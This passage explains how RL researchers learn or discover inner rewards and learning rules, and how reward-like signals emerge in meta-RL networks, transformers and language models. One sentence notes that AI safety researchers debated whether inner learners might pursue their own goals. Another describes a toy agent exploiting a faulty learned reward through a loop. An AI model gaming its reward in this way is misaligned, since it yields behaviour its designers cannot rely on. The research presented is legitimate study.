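The Capture the Flag agents improved their reward tables by random changes, which works for a table of 13 numbers. But a neural network reward function has thousands of weights, and a random change gives little information about any one of them. A more direct method is to use calculus to calculate how the agent would have turned out with a slightly different inner reward, and then adjust the reward accordingly. This is possible because the agent's learning update is a formula.

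### Differentiating through an update

Let $\theta$ (theta) stand for the agent's weights and $\eta$ (eta) for the weights of its inner reward function. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) describes the method as optimization on two levels. On the lower level, the agent takes a learning step to earn more inner reward:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta)$$

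Here $J_\eta(\theta)$ is the inner reward the agent can expect, $\nabla_\theta$ is the slope with respect to the agent's weights, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The updated agent then acts again, and the experimenter measures its outer return, $G(\theta')$. The inner reward affects this return only by changing the agent, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\eta G = \frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta'} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\, \nabla_\eta G$$

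This slope is the *meta-gradient*, and $\beta$ (beta) sets how far the inner reward moves along it.

Suppose an agent can pick up a key or ignore it. If it picks up the key, it always goes on to open a box worth 1 point of outer reward. The key itself gives no outer reward. The agent has a single weight $\theta$, which starts at 0, and it picks up the key with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so $p$ starts at 0.5. Its inner reward for picking up the key, $\eta$, also starts at 0. Let $\alpha$ be 4 and $\beta$ be 1.

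Each round starts with a new agent with $\theta = 0$. The expected inner reward is $\eta p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $\eta p(1-p)$, which is $\eta/4$ for a new agent. A gradient step with step size 4 therefore gives $\theta' = \eta$, so $\partial\theta'/\partial\eta = 1$. The outer return is the updated agent's probability of taking the key, $p'$, and its slope with respect to $\theta'$ is $p'(1-p')$.

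| Round | Inner reward for the key | Chance of taking the key after learning | Meta-gradient | New inner reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.562 | 0.246 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.731 |

In the first round the agent learns nothing, because its inner reward is zero whatever it does. The meta-gradient is still positive, since an agent with a small reward for the key would have opened more boxes. In practice researchers estimate these gradients from sampled games, so the game can be a black box. Only the reward function and the agent's update have to be differentiable.

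### A reward network trained over whole lifetimes

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues used meta-gradients to find the kind of rewards that Singh and colleagues had found by testing every candidate. The learned reward function was a recurrent network that took in everything that had happened in the agent's life so far, including the outer rewards, and output one number per step.

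Each lifetime started with a random policy and consisted of many episodes, or separate attempts at a task. The agent learned only from the inner reward, and only the reward network carried over to the next lifetime. The outer goal was the return over the whole lifetime, so an episode that ended badly could still be worthwhile if the agent learned something from it.

| World | Set-up | What the learned reward encouraged |
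|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | An invisible goal stays in one place for 200 episodes | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | Three objects keep their values for 50 episodes. A is worth −1 to 1, B −0.5 to 0 and C 0 to 0.5 | Trying A and C once each, then sticking to the better one, and always avoiding B |
| Key-Box | The objects are now boxes that need a key, and everything moves each episode | Fetching the key before going to a box |
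| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Becoming less committed to the best object shortly before a swap |

In Empty Rooms, two standard hand-designed curiosity rewards also sent agents to new places, but kept distracting them after they had found the goal. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration at that point, because each lifetime had only one goal. In Key-Box, agents that learned from the outer reward never opened a box, while the learned reward led to nearly optimal behavior.

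In the last world, the reward network began to penalize the agent a few episodes before each swap for going to the object that was still the best. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted faster when the values changed. The reward network could anticipate the swap because it had been trained over many lifetimes with the same schedule, whereas a single agent had no way to predict it.

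Part of this signal is just the designer's score repeated from memory, because the network had to read the outer rewards to find out whether A or C was better in a particular lifetime. The penalty for B and the reward for the key are the network's own ratings. The key never brings any outer reward, but the network learned from earlier lifetimes that it was worth having. Because it had a memory, this reward network held both the lasting facts that Singh and colleagues assigned to reward and the local ones they assigned to value. It performed much worse without the history as input.

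The learned reward also worked for agents that differed from those used to train it. Zheng and colleagues reversed the controls, so that "left" moved an agent right, and in another test added four diagonal moves. They also gave the reward to agents that used Q-learning instead of the original algorithm. All these agents learned from it, because it depended on where they went and not on which action took them there. A rival method called RL², which trains a network to learn within its own memory, scored higher on the original task but did badly with reversed controls. A learned reward takes effect more slowly than a ready-made policy because the agent has to learn from it first, but it still works after changes that make the policy useless.

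### Searching for the whole learning rule

Besides a reward, learning requires a rule that converts experience into changes in the agent's weights, and researchers have searched for such rules as well.

OpenAI's Evolved Policy Gradients, the two-loop example from the first section, replaces the learning rule's loss with a neural network. The outer loop uses *evolution strategies*. It makes copies of the loss network with small random changes, trains a new agent with each copy, and moves the network toward the changes that led to higher final returns. This estimates a slope without differentiating through the agent's updates. To help the search at the start, the researchers mixed in a standard loss and then gradually removed it.

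In most tasks the loss network did not receive the outer reward. OpenAI added it only where an agent's observations could not reveal what counted as success. For example, a hopping robot had to find out whether it was rewarded for going forward or backward. In the other tasks a new agent could learn without the outer reward, so the loss network must have contained some way to tell good outcomes from bad. That is close to an inner reward, although a designer supplied the network and its output is a correction rather than a rating.

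OpenAI also evolved a loss that taught simulated ants to reach targets on the right side of an arena. When the targets were on the left, new ants trained with the same loss learned to walk left, while an RL² agent kept walking right. But OpenAI did not expect such a loss to help with a very different task, such as playing Space Invaders.

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes and Miao (2021) searched for losses that people can read. Each candidate was a graph of basic operations, and the search mutated a population of about 300 candidates tens of thousands of times. Starting from random graphs, it rediscovered the temporal-difference method from the first section. When it started from DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, it repeatedly found ways to stop value estimates from growing too large. The search found one such rule, DQNReg, using only simple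 tasks without images, yet an agent trained with it scored 65,516 on the Atari game Road Runner, compared with 39,544 for DQN.

The candidate rules already had access to the outer reward, so a good rule needed a way to forecast it but didn't need to invent another. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* provides better evidence of this, because Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) did not supply the idea of a forecast. Their agents chose actions and also produced 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the learning rule, set targets for these numbers and adjusted the agent's actions. They trained the rule with meta-gradients in small grid worlds and similar toy tasks.

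Some of the 30 numbers became large near rewarding squares, and the large values then spread to neighboring squares, much as the win spread backward in the first section's toy game. These numbers came to work like value estimates, although nobody had designed them to predict reward. A version of the rule that used a ready-made value estimate did much worse.

### What DiscoRL's predictions track

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) expanded this approach. A large population of agents played different games and shared one learning rule, a network that started out random. Meta-gradients improved the rule according to how well the agents played. The agents again made predictions with no assigned meaning, alongside standard ones such as the value of an action.

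The researchers used Disco57, the rule discovered on 57 Atari games, to train new agents on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two sets of games not used to discover it. They then added those games to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, Sokoban and the dungeon game NetHack. They report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks and improved as the number and variety of training games increased. The transfer results are more impressive than the Atari results, since Disco57 was tested on the same Atari games it was discovered on.

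DiscoRL's advantage may depend on the size of the agents. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) trained small agents for 4 million steps on six standard tasks, giving them the games' memory contents instead of images as input on Atari. DQN had a higher average score than Disco103 on four of the six. It scored 188 to Disco103's 94 on a moon-landing task, but Disco103 won on the Atari game Q*bert by 874 to 409. Gaspard also repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale, using 16 games made from random neural networks. The resulting rule beat its untrained version on all 26 test games but usually lost to DQN. This is useful independent evidence that the procedure works, though it comes from a single run.

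Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL's invented predictions carry information about large rewards in the near future and about the future entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how undecided the agent will be. The rule uses these predictions to calculate its targets, so they influence learning, unlike the value estimate of a network that has stopped learning.

These predictions still don't count as inner reward. A prediction of a large reward forecasts the designer's score, and a prediction of entropy describes the agent's behavior without rating it as good or bad. The rule is also unlikely to give agents an inborn preference for particular things because, according to Gaspard's description, it takes in actions, rewards and the agent's predictions, but not what the agent observes. A new agent's predictions are random, so at first only the outer reward can mark food as better than lava.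 The loss network in Evolved Policy Gradients could make such distinctions because its input included the agent's observations.

The rule could still contain something like a reward for exploring if it pushed agents to keep their options open whatever the score. An experimenter could test for this by setting every outer reward to zero and checking whether new agents still learn to prefer the same kinds of situation.

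Later studies of Disco103 also suggest that its internal signals have functions other than rating events. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined the memory that the rule carries from one update to the next. In a simple catching game, Disco103 learned well when every reward was multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When its memory was repeatedly reset, it failed at multipliers below 1. The memory therefore helps the rule learn from small rewards, but the rewards still come from the game.

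Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained Disco103 agents alongside partners that were also learning. The invented predictions drifted until they were spread almost evenly over every possible outcome, so they forecast almost nothing. They still helped keep the agents' policies from collapsing, even though they could hardly have given the agents information about what was good.

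### Learning from a copy of someone else's reward

An agent can also acquire an inner reward by copying. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, modeled a child who learns from a caregiver's approval and later has to manage alone. An agent moved through a 5 by 5 grid with three obstacles. It received a reward of 0.4 from a simulated caregiver for reaching a green square and a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and only the penalty remained. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square.

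Another agent had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. Once the caregiver was gone, the agent learned from these predictions instead. It kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

Unlike V(C) in the first section's toy game, the copied reward did not fade, because nothing corrected it after the outer reward stopped. Agents that had grown up with one obstacle also used the copy to learn to deal with five, and did about as well as agents that still had a caregiver.

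This is the clearest example in this section of a signal that passes the persistence test, but the designers built the reward module, trained it directly on the caregiver's rewards and programmed the agent to switch to it. The agent never had to discover that reaching the square was good, or that keeping a copy of the reward would be useful.

Inner rewards can also mislead an agent when nothing corrects them. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the copy on a twelfth of the data, the agent visited the green square less after the caregiver left, but its inner reward rose because it had found a loop that earned high reward from the faulty copy. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the square, which required the agent to move a boulder out of that player's way. With a well-trained copy, the agent kept helping after the caregiver left.

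### Where the gradients fail

The key example had only one update, but a real agent makes thousands, and each depends on the one before. For an agent with a single weight, the effect of the inner reward carries forward as

$$\frac{\partial \theta_{k+1}}{\partial \eta} = \left(1 + \alpha \frac{\partial^2 J_\eta}{\partial \theta_k^2}\right)\frac{\partial \theta_k}{\partial \eta} + \alpha \frac{\partial^2 J_\eta}{\partial \eta\, \partial \theta_k}$$

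The term in brackets multiplies the earlier effect at every update. Over 100 updates, a constant term of 1.1 makes an early effect grow almost 14,000-fold, while 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size. The second derivatives are also demanding to compute when there are millions of weights. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) compares theoretical methods partly by whether they avoid them.

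The usual solution is to differentiate through only a few updates at a time. Zheng and colleagues used five, although some of their agents' lifetimes included thousands. This biases the search toward inner rewards that help quickly. For Sorg's fishing agents, the best inner reward for a short life was the opposite of the best one for a long life, so such a search could choose badly for long-lived agents. Zheng and colleagues reduced the problem by adding an estimate of the outer return for the rest of the lifetime, which they found crucial for learning across episodes.

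Training can be unstable even with short windows. The 2020 learning rule with 30 unlabeled numbers needed four extra terms to keep its updates and predictions from becoming extreme. It also needed the size of the agents' learning steps to be adjusted separately for each environment, because a step that was too large in one and too small in another pulled the shared rule in opposite directions.

Meta-gradients also depend on some early success. If no sampled agent earns outer reward, the estimated gradient is zero and the inner reward does not change. This would have been a problem in Capture the Flag, where beginners' games ended in draws.

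In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding learning rules. They used meta-gradients for only one type of rule and evolution strategies for the others, citing earlier work in which evolution often found better rules. They also asked a language model, o3-mini, to propose rules as code. With only a few easily understood inputs, its proposals worked best on unfamiliar tasks, but they stayed close to the known algorithms it started from. With many inputs, its proposals failed badly in one test, and evolved networks did much better. Current language models are far more capable than o3-mini, so they may not share this weakness.

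Because each search took so much compute, Goldie and colleagues ran it only once, so small differences between the methods may be due to luck. All the rules they compared learned from a reward that the designers supplied. The comparison can therefore guide the search for better ways of learning from a given reward, but it does not show which method would be best at finding the reward itself.

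## Networks that develop reward signals nobody designed

Researchers have produced an inner loop that nobody designed many times, using only a recurrent network and an outer score. They have much more rarely produced a way of rating events that nobody designed, because in most of these experiments the network receives the designer's score as an input.

### A network that learns with frozen weights

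In meta-reinforcement learning, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a recurrent network on a long series of related tasks until the network can learn a new task of the same kind without any change to its weights. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) described this method in November 2016.

The simplest such tasks are bandits, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. Each lever gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, unknown to the agent, and otherwise gives nothing. Wang and colleagues drew two new probabilities at random for every episode of 100 pulls. Before each pull, the network received its last choice, the resulting reward, and the pull number. The network had 48 memory units, which the experimenters reset at the start of every episode. After 20,000 training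 episodes, they set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

Suppose that in one test episode a pull of the left lever wins 25 percent of the time and a pull of the right lever wins 75 percent of the time. The table shows how the first pulls might go and what an ideal statistician would estimate from them. Since every probability was equally likely at first, the estimate for a lever is its number of wins plus 1, divided by its number of pulls plus 2.

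| Pull | Choice | Reward | Estimate for left | Estimate for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Right | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The network does not have to store these exact numbers. But its weights do not change between the first pull and the fifth, so whatever it has learned about the levers from those pulls must be in its memory.

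Wang and colleagues measured performance by regret, the expected reward an agent loses by making worse choices. In this episode, each pull of the left lever adds 0.5 to regret. The trained networks had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed bandit methods, and more than the Gittins index, which is optimal here. These results come from the best 5 of 100 training settings, so a typical network probably did worse.

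Duan and colleagues tested their network on problems with more levers and recorded the total reward. The network could slightly outscore the Gittins index because they had to use an approximation of the index.

| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
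| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did worse than the Gittins method on the largest problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, it performed as well as that method. The shortfall therefore came from the outer loop, because a network of this size could carry out a better learning procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found.

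### The inner procedure is not a copy of the outer one

The training tasks shape an inner loop that emerges this way. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on linked levers, where the two reward probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one lever gives a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. If the first pull of the left lever fails, the chance that the right lever is better rises from 50 to 90 percent, even though the agent has never pulled it. Standard bandit methods treat each lever separately, so they don't use this information. Networks that had trained on linked levers found the better lever faster.

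*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang and Kurth-Nelson, 2018) examined how quickly a trained network adjusts its choices. The task alternated between periods when the levers' reward probabilities were stable and periods when they kept changing. With its weights frozen, the network learned faster in the changeable periods, as people do in the same task, and 37 percent of its memory units tracked how changeable the task was. Its inner learning rate was thousands of times larger than that of the algorithm that trained it, which was 0.00005.

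They propose that the brain works similarly, with dopamine slowly adjusting the connections of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, until its ongoing activity can learn new tasks by itself. In one simulation, units in the network represented the last action, the last reward and the current value of a choice, all of which other researchers had found in recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* cites a 2023 experiment by Hattori and colleagues as further support. Learning from one session to the next depended on changes to connections in part of this region, while learning within a session depended on activity there.

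If the theory is right, animals have a second inner loop inside the first. But the theory doesn't explain where the ratings come from, because the prefrontal network in the model receives information about rewards from elsewhere, as the bandit network does.

### Whose reward the bandit network learns from

Wang and colleagues also removed the reward from the network's inputs and changed nothing else. Performance fell to chance because no other input distinguished winning pulls from losing ones.

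In the bandit experiments, the signal drives learning, but the designer still provides the rating. If an experimenter fed the network false wins for the left lever, it would keep choosing left. These experiments provide little evidence about whether a network could make its own rating, because a bandit shows the player nothing except the payout, and no system could do better than chance without it.

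### Whether the result should surprise anyone

According to Wang and Kurth-Nelson, the inner learning procedure emerges from three conditions: the network has a memory and information about its past actions and rewards, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains its weights, and the tasks form a related series. In 2020 this account started an argument among AI safety researchers. Some took it as evidence that learning systems strongly tend to produce other learning systems inside themselves, which might then pursue their own goals.

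The main objection is that the result, though it can fairly be called learning, follows from the basic theory of reinforcement learning. A bandit player can't see which lever is better, so any good policy has to depend on the rewards from earlier pulls. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies when it works, so training on bandits should produce a network whose choices depend on past rewards.

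This objection seems right about the existence of the inner loop, and it even suggests that inner loops are common. An agent has reason to develop one whenever its observations correlate with reward and reflect its past actions, something carries information forward in time, and the task varies. Most interesting problems meet all these conditions. Even a single maze is a varied task if the agent starts from different places, and an agent without a memory can sometimes carry information forward by leaving marks in its surroundings.

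This argument uses "learning" in a very broad sense. A bandit network identifies which task it is facing from a familiar family, which is a much smaller achievement than acquiring a skill its training never covered. Some researchers expect larger agents to develop planning in the same way. The best action under uncertainty is the one that does well across the worlds the agent might be in, and the agent could find it by imagining several of those worlds and comparing the results. But a network could also learn shortcuts that give similar answers, and other researchers doubt that learned planning would ever work as well as planning that programmers write.

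A network's behavior alone doesn't show what it computes. In the episode above, a player that repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss would choose the better lever about 75 percent of the time. It would collect about 62 rewards in 100 pulls, compared with 50 for random choice and 75 for always picking the better lever. This player remembers only its last choice and the outcome, but to an observer it would appear to learn. A network that beats Thompson sampling must be doing something more elaborate, but finding out what requires looking inside it.

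### Prediction errors that emerge in transformers

The clearest evidence of what happens inside these networks comes from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer passes a sequence of items through a stack of layers, each of which combines information from different items. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to estimate the value of a state from a record listing each state, the next state and the reward in between. Training rewarded accurate estimates but didn't specify how to compute them.

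They first proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out temporal-difference learning as it reads the record, one round of corrections per layer:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \left( R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^{\top}\phi_{j+1} - w_l^{\top}\phi_j \right) \phi_j$$

Here $\phi_j$ is a list of numbers describing the state at step $j$, $n$ is the number of steps in the record, and $w_l$ is the set of weights, after $l$ layers, that turns a state's description into an estimate of its value. The expression in brackets is the prediction error.

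As an example, the transformer can be given the record of one play of the first section's toy game, from A to B to C to the win, with $\alpha/n$ set to 0.5. After one layer, its estimates for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.5. After two they are 0, 0.225 and 0.75, and after three they are 0.101, 0.45 and 0.875. These match the earlier learner's estimates after one, two and three games, but the transformer computes them from a single game, processing it once per layer without changing its weights.

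In this arrangement, the slot for each step first holds the step's reward and later holds its prediction error. For the winning step, the value in the slot falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 as the win becomes less surprising.

More importantly, training alone produced temporal-difference learning. Wang, Blaser and colleagues started three-layer transformers from random weights and trained them on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched those in the proof, apart from their overall scale. The same networks could have implemented a rival method called residual gradient, but training did not produce it. Training also failed to produce temporal-difference learning when the tasks were too similar, for instance when the probabilities of moving between states were the same in every task.

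A prediction error can therefore arise in a network where nobody put one. The outer training loop may have helped, since it also used temporal-difference learning. The error concerns a reward that appears explicitly in the record, so the network has learned to predict the designer's score and has not rated anything itself. These transformers also chose no actions, and most of the analysis concerns a simplified design. The theory of why training favors this solution covers only a single layer. It shows that training would stay within a family of solutions that includes this one, but not that training must reach it.

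Two papers extend the range of networks that could work this way. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) gives weights that do so in transformers closer to those in general use. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a single layer can repeat the correction many times if it feeds its output back as input. These results show what suitable weights can do, but they don't establish that training finds them.

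In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on planning tasks modeled on rodent experiments. The network stored intermediate results in its memory while it gathered experience, then looked them up when it had to decide. Fang found that this strategy matched neither of the two standard families, which learn values from experience or plan with a model of the world. Training on rewards can thus produce prediction errors, but a network that learns from reward may not contain them. Researchers have also reported reward-like signals in large language models, whose training is very different.

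### Networks that never receive the score

An agent doesn't need to receive its reward as a number if it can see something that accompanies reward. The experiment closest to an undesigned inner reward is in *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (Ben-Iwhiwhu et al., 2020), where the agents received only images. They had to find a reward whose location could change during their lives, and a bright square appeared in the image where the reward was. The experimenters used the reward to decide which agents would reproduce, but never passed it to the networks.

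Some of the evolved networks, but not all, contained neurons that responded to the bright square. Nothing in the design specified that this pattern mattered, so selection must have favored networks that could detect it. Some networks also had neurons that responded to particular locations, which would help an agent find its way.

Evolution produced the response to the square, and each agent learned where the reward was, which fits the division of labor that Singh and colleagues described.

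Whether the neurons acted as an inner reward depends on what they were connected to. The networks used a design that Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, had introduced. Besides ordinary neurons, which help choose actions, it has modulatory neurons, which strengthen or weaken the learning at the neurons they reach. In simplified form, the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ changes by

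$$\Delta w_{ji} = M_i\, \eta\, x_j x_i$$

where $x_j$ and $x_i$ are the activities of the two neurons, $\eta$ is a fixed learning rate, and $M_i$ is the modulatory signal arriving at neuron $i$. Suppose both neurons are fully active, with activities of 1, and $\eta$ is 0.1. If $M_i$ is 0, the connection stays as it was. If $M_i$ is 1, the connection grows by 0.1.

When an agent turns left and finds the bright square, the neuron that responds to the square might send a modulatory signal while the neurons that caused the turn are still active. This would strengthen the connections that produced the turn and make the agent more likely to turn left next time, so the neuron would be an inner reward in the full sense. If the neuron connects only to ordinary neurons, it might make the agent stop at the square or head home, but it would not cause learning.

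Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues do not report which of these was the case or whether the neurons were modulatory, and they did not remove the neurons to see what would happen. The experiment therefore shows only that an observer can detect a response to the reward cue in some of the networks. It is reasonable to guess that this response controlled learning, but nobody has shown that it did.

The guess has some indirect support. An agent that adapts when the reward moves must base later choices on what it found earlier, and these agents could get that information only from the images. So a network that adapts well has to respond differently when it finds the square than when it doesn't, and this difference has to last long enough to affect later choices. But it could last in the network's ongoing activity, with no change to the connections, as it does in the maze network of the first section. It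 could also be spread over many neurons, which might explain why some networks had no single neuron for the cue.

Two interventions would answer the question fairly directly. An experimenter could block only the neuron's modulatory effects and check whether the agent still notices the square but no longer learns from it, or could run the teaching test by switching the neuron on whenever the agent reaches a chosen empty corner.

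Even if the answer is yes, the designers would be partly responsible for the result. They provided modulatory neurons, which only control learning, and what activates them was left to evolve. That is more help than a plain recurrent network gets, but much less than Kanagawa and Doya gave their agents, whose reward function already contained a counter for food.

Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also tested RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, giving it images but not the reward as input. It did poorly, although the outer loop still trained it on the reward. This suggests that a network doesn't readily learn which observations mean success, even when learning this would increase its reward. One comparison can't show how general the difficulty is, because more training or more varied tasks might have overcome it.

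### Selection can speed up learning without an inner reward

Selection can also produce fast learners in other ways. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved only the starting weights of networks. In each generation, they trained every network for a while with an ordinary gradient method, then selected the ones that performed best. Offspring inherited their parents' weights from *before* that training, with small random changes, so nothing a parent had learned passed directly to the next generation.

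One task was to learn facts about things, for example that a canary can fly. Networks that had not evolved needed an average of 1,597 rounds of training to reach the required accuracy, while networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. The evolved networks were no better at the task before this training, so selection had made them learn faster without building in the facts.

The method failed on the other task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps and untrained ones for about 7. Networks trained by the gradient method alone, or by ordinary evolution alone, reached the maximum of 1,000. Still, the evolved networks responded to situations more like the successful networks did, which Midler and Vazquez interpret as hidden learning.

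The journal *eLife* published the work with its reviews in August 2026 and rated the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer thought the method was a rediscovery of an existing one, and suspected that evolution had simply made the network's internal descriptions of different things more distinct. Another asked for a comparison without selection, in which a network trains briefly, receives some random changes and trains again. Until someone runs that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from selection.

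The researchers supplied both the learning rule and the measure of success in each task, so no reward function evolved. The tenfold gain came from a better starting point. Faster learning across generations is therefore weak evidence of an inner reward unless the experimenter also finds the signal and shows that the network learns from it.

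## Reward-like signals inside language models

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, and only the second involves a reward. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. It gives every possible token a probability, and training raises the probability of the one that comes next. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) calls this text "passive data" because the model had no part in producing it. In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes those that receive high rewards more likely.

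In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often gives the whole answer a single score, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO, a widely used training method in which the model writes several answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, every token in the right answers gets an adjusted score of about +1.73, and every token in the wrong ones gets about −0.58. A mistake that the model later corrects in a right answer therefore gets the same adjusted score as the step that solved the problem.

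The outer reward is about as sparse as a reward for winning a chess game. But unlike an untrained chess program, the language model has already learned a great deal from text, possibly including signals for how well a piece of reasoning is going.

### A forecast of success in a few coordinates

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called the hidden state. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for reward-related information in these lists. They call each position in the list a "neuron", but "coordinate" is more accurate.

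The first step was to train a value probe to estimate, from the hidden state at one layer, the chance that the finished answer will be correct. The training used temporal-difference learning, with the answer's correctness as the only reward. The language model did not change.

Next they pruned the probe by removing the coordinates whose weights had the smallest total absolute size. They tested the pruned probe on hidden states from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They measured AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher estimate to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Removing 99 percent of the coordinates hardly changed it. This held for models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, and for mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

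The pruned probes forecast modestly well, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the probe on both sets. The probes read layers 2 to 4, where the model has barely begun to process the question, so they may partly detect how hard a question looks. The signal is stronger at the end of a written answer, where the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

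Xu and colleagues also looked for prediction errors, and named the coordinates that carry them after animal dopamine cells. They divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer many times from each break. If 3 in 10 continuations succeed when started before a paragraph and 8 in 10 succeed when started after it, the paragraph raised the chance of success by 0.5. They trained a second probe to predict this change from the hidden states, using only paragraphs that changed the chance by more than 0.3, and pruned it as they had the first.

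The main example is coordinate 1517 in layer 5. In one answer, it peaked when the model found the key step of a problem it had seemed likely to fail. In another, it dipped where the reasoning went wrong. These are selected examples, and the overall relationship is weaker. Averaged over all layers of one model, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the actual changes was 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

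Even so, using the signal to choose what a model wrote next improved its accuracy. When the researchers had a model write four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one the probe rated highest, average accuracy over three models was 72.3 percent. Picking a version at random gave 66.1 percent, and picking by asking the model how likely each version was to be correct gave 67.3 percent.

### Silencing the value coordinates

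To test whether the model uses the value coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of them to zero in one layer at a time. They then ran the model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The unmodified model got 75.2 percent of them right.

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value coordinates | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
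| Random | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| Top coordinates of a next-token probe | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| Those with the largest weights | 74.6 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Chosen by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 65.8 |

The damage was also selective. Silencing the value coordinates in layer 2 reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0 to 52.8 percent and on science questions from 82.2 to 66.2 percent. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little, rising from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one and falling from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on the other.

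This result is striking, but it doesn't establish that the model reasons by using a forecast of success. The factual test used only layer 2, where silencing did the least harm. In layer 5, accuracy fell almost to zero, possibly because the model had stopped producing sensible text at all. Factual answers are also short, while a mathematical solution can go wrong at any of hundreds of tokens, so a small general fault would do more damage to mathematics. In the next-token comparison, silencing the coordinates that best predicted the next token did no harm, even though the model writes by predicting tokens. A coordinate's importance to a probe may therefore be a poor guide to its importance to the model.

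Some coordinates may be vital to everything a language model does. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone" neurons, a tiny set whose removal makes a language model collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with unusually large weights did serious damage, but less. The researchers located the keystone neurons with a few prompts, using a procedure that did not depend on reward.

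Xu and colleagues call their own interventions preliminary. They note that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different coordinates, and that the selected coordinates might overlap with those that have unusually large values. They silenced one standard set of large-valued coordinates in layer 2, which left accuracy at 76.0 percent, but they still consider the problem open. They have not studied models with more than 32 billion parameters or tasks without a clear score, and they say the comparison with dopamine does not establish a biological correspondence. In their abstract and conclusion, they are less cautious and present the same experiments as causal evidence.

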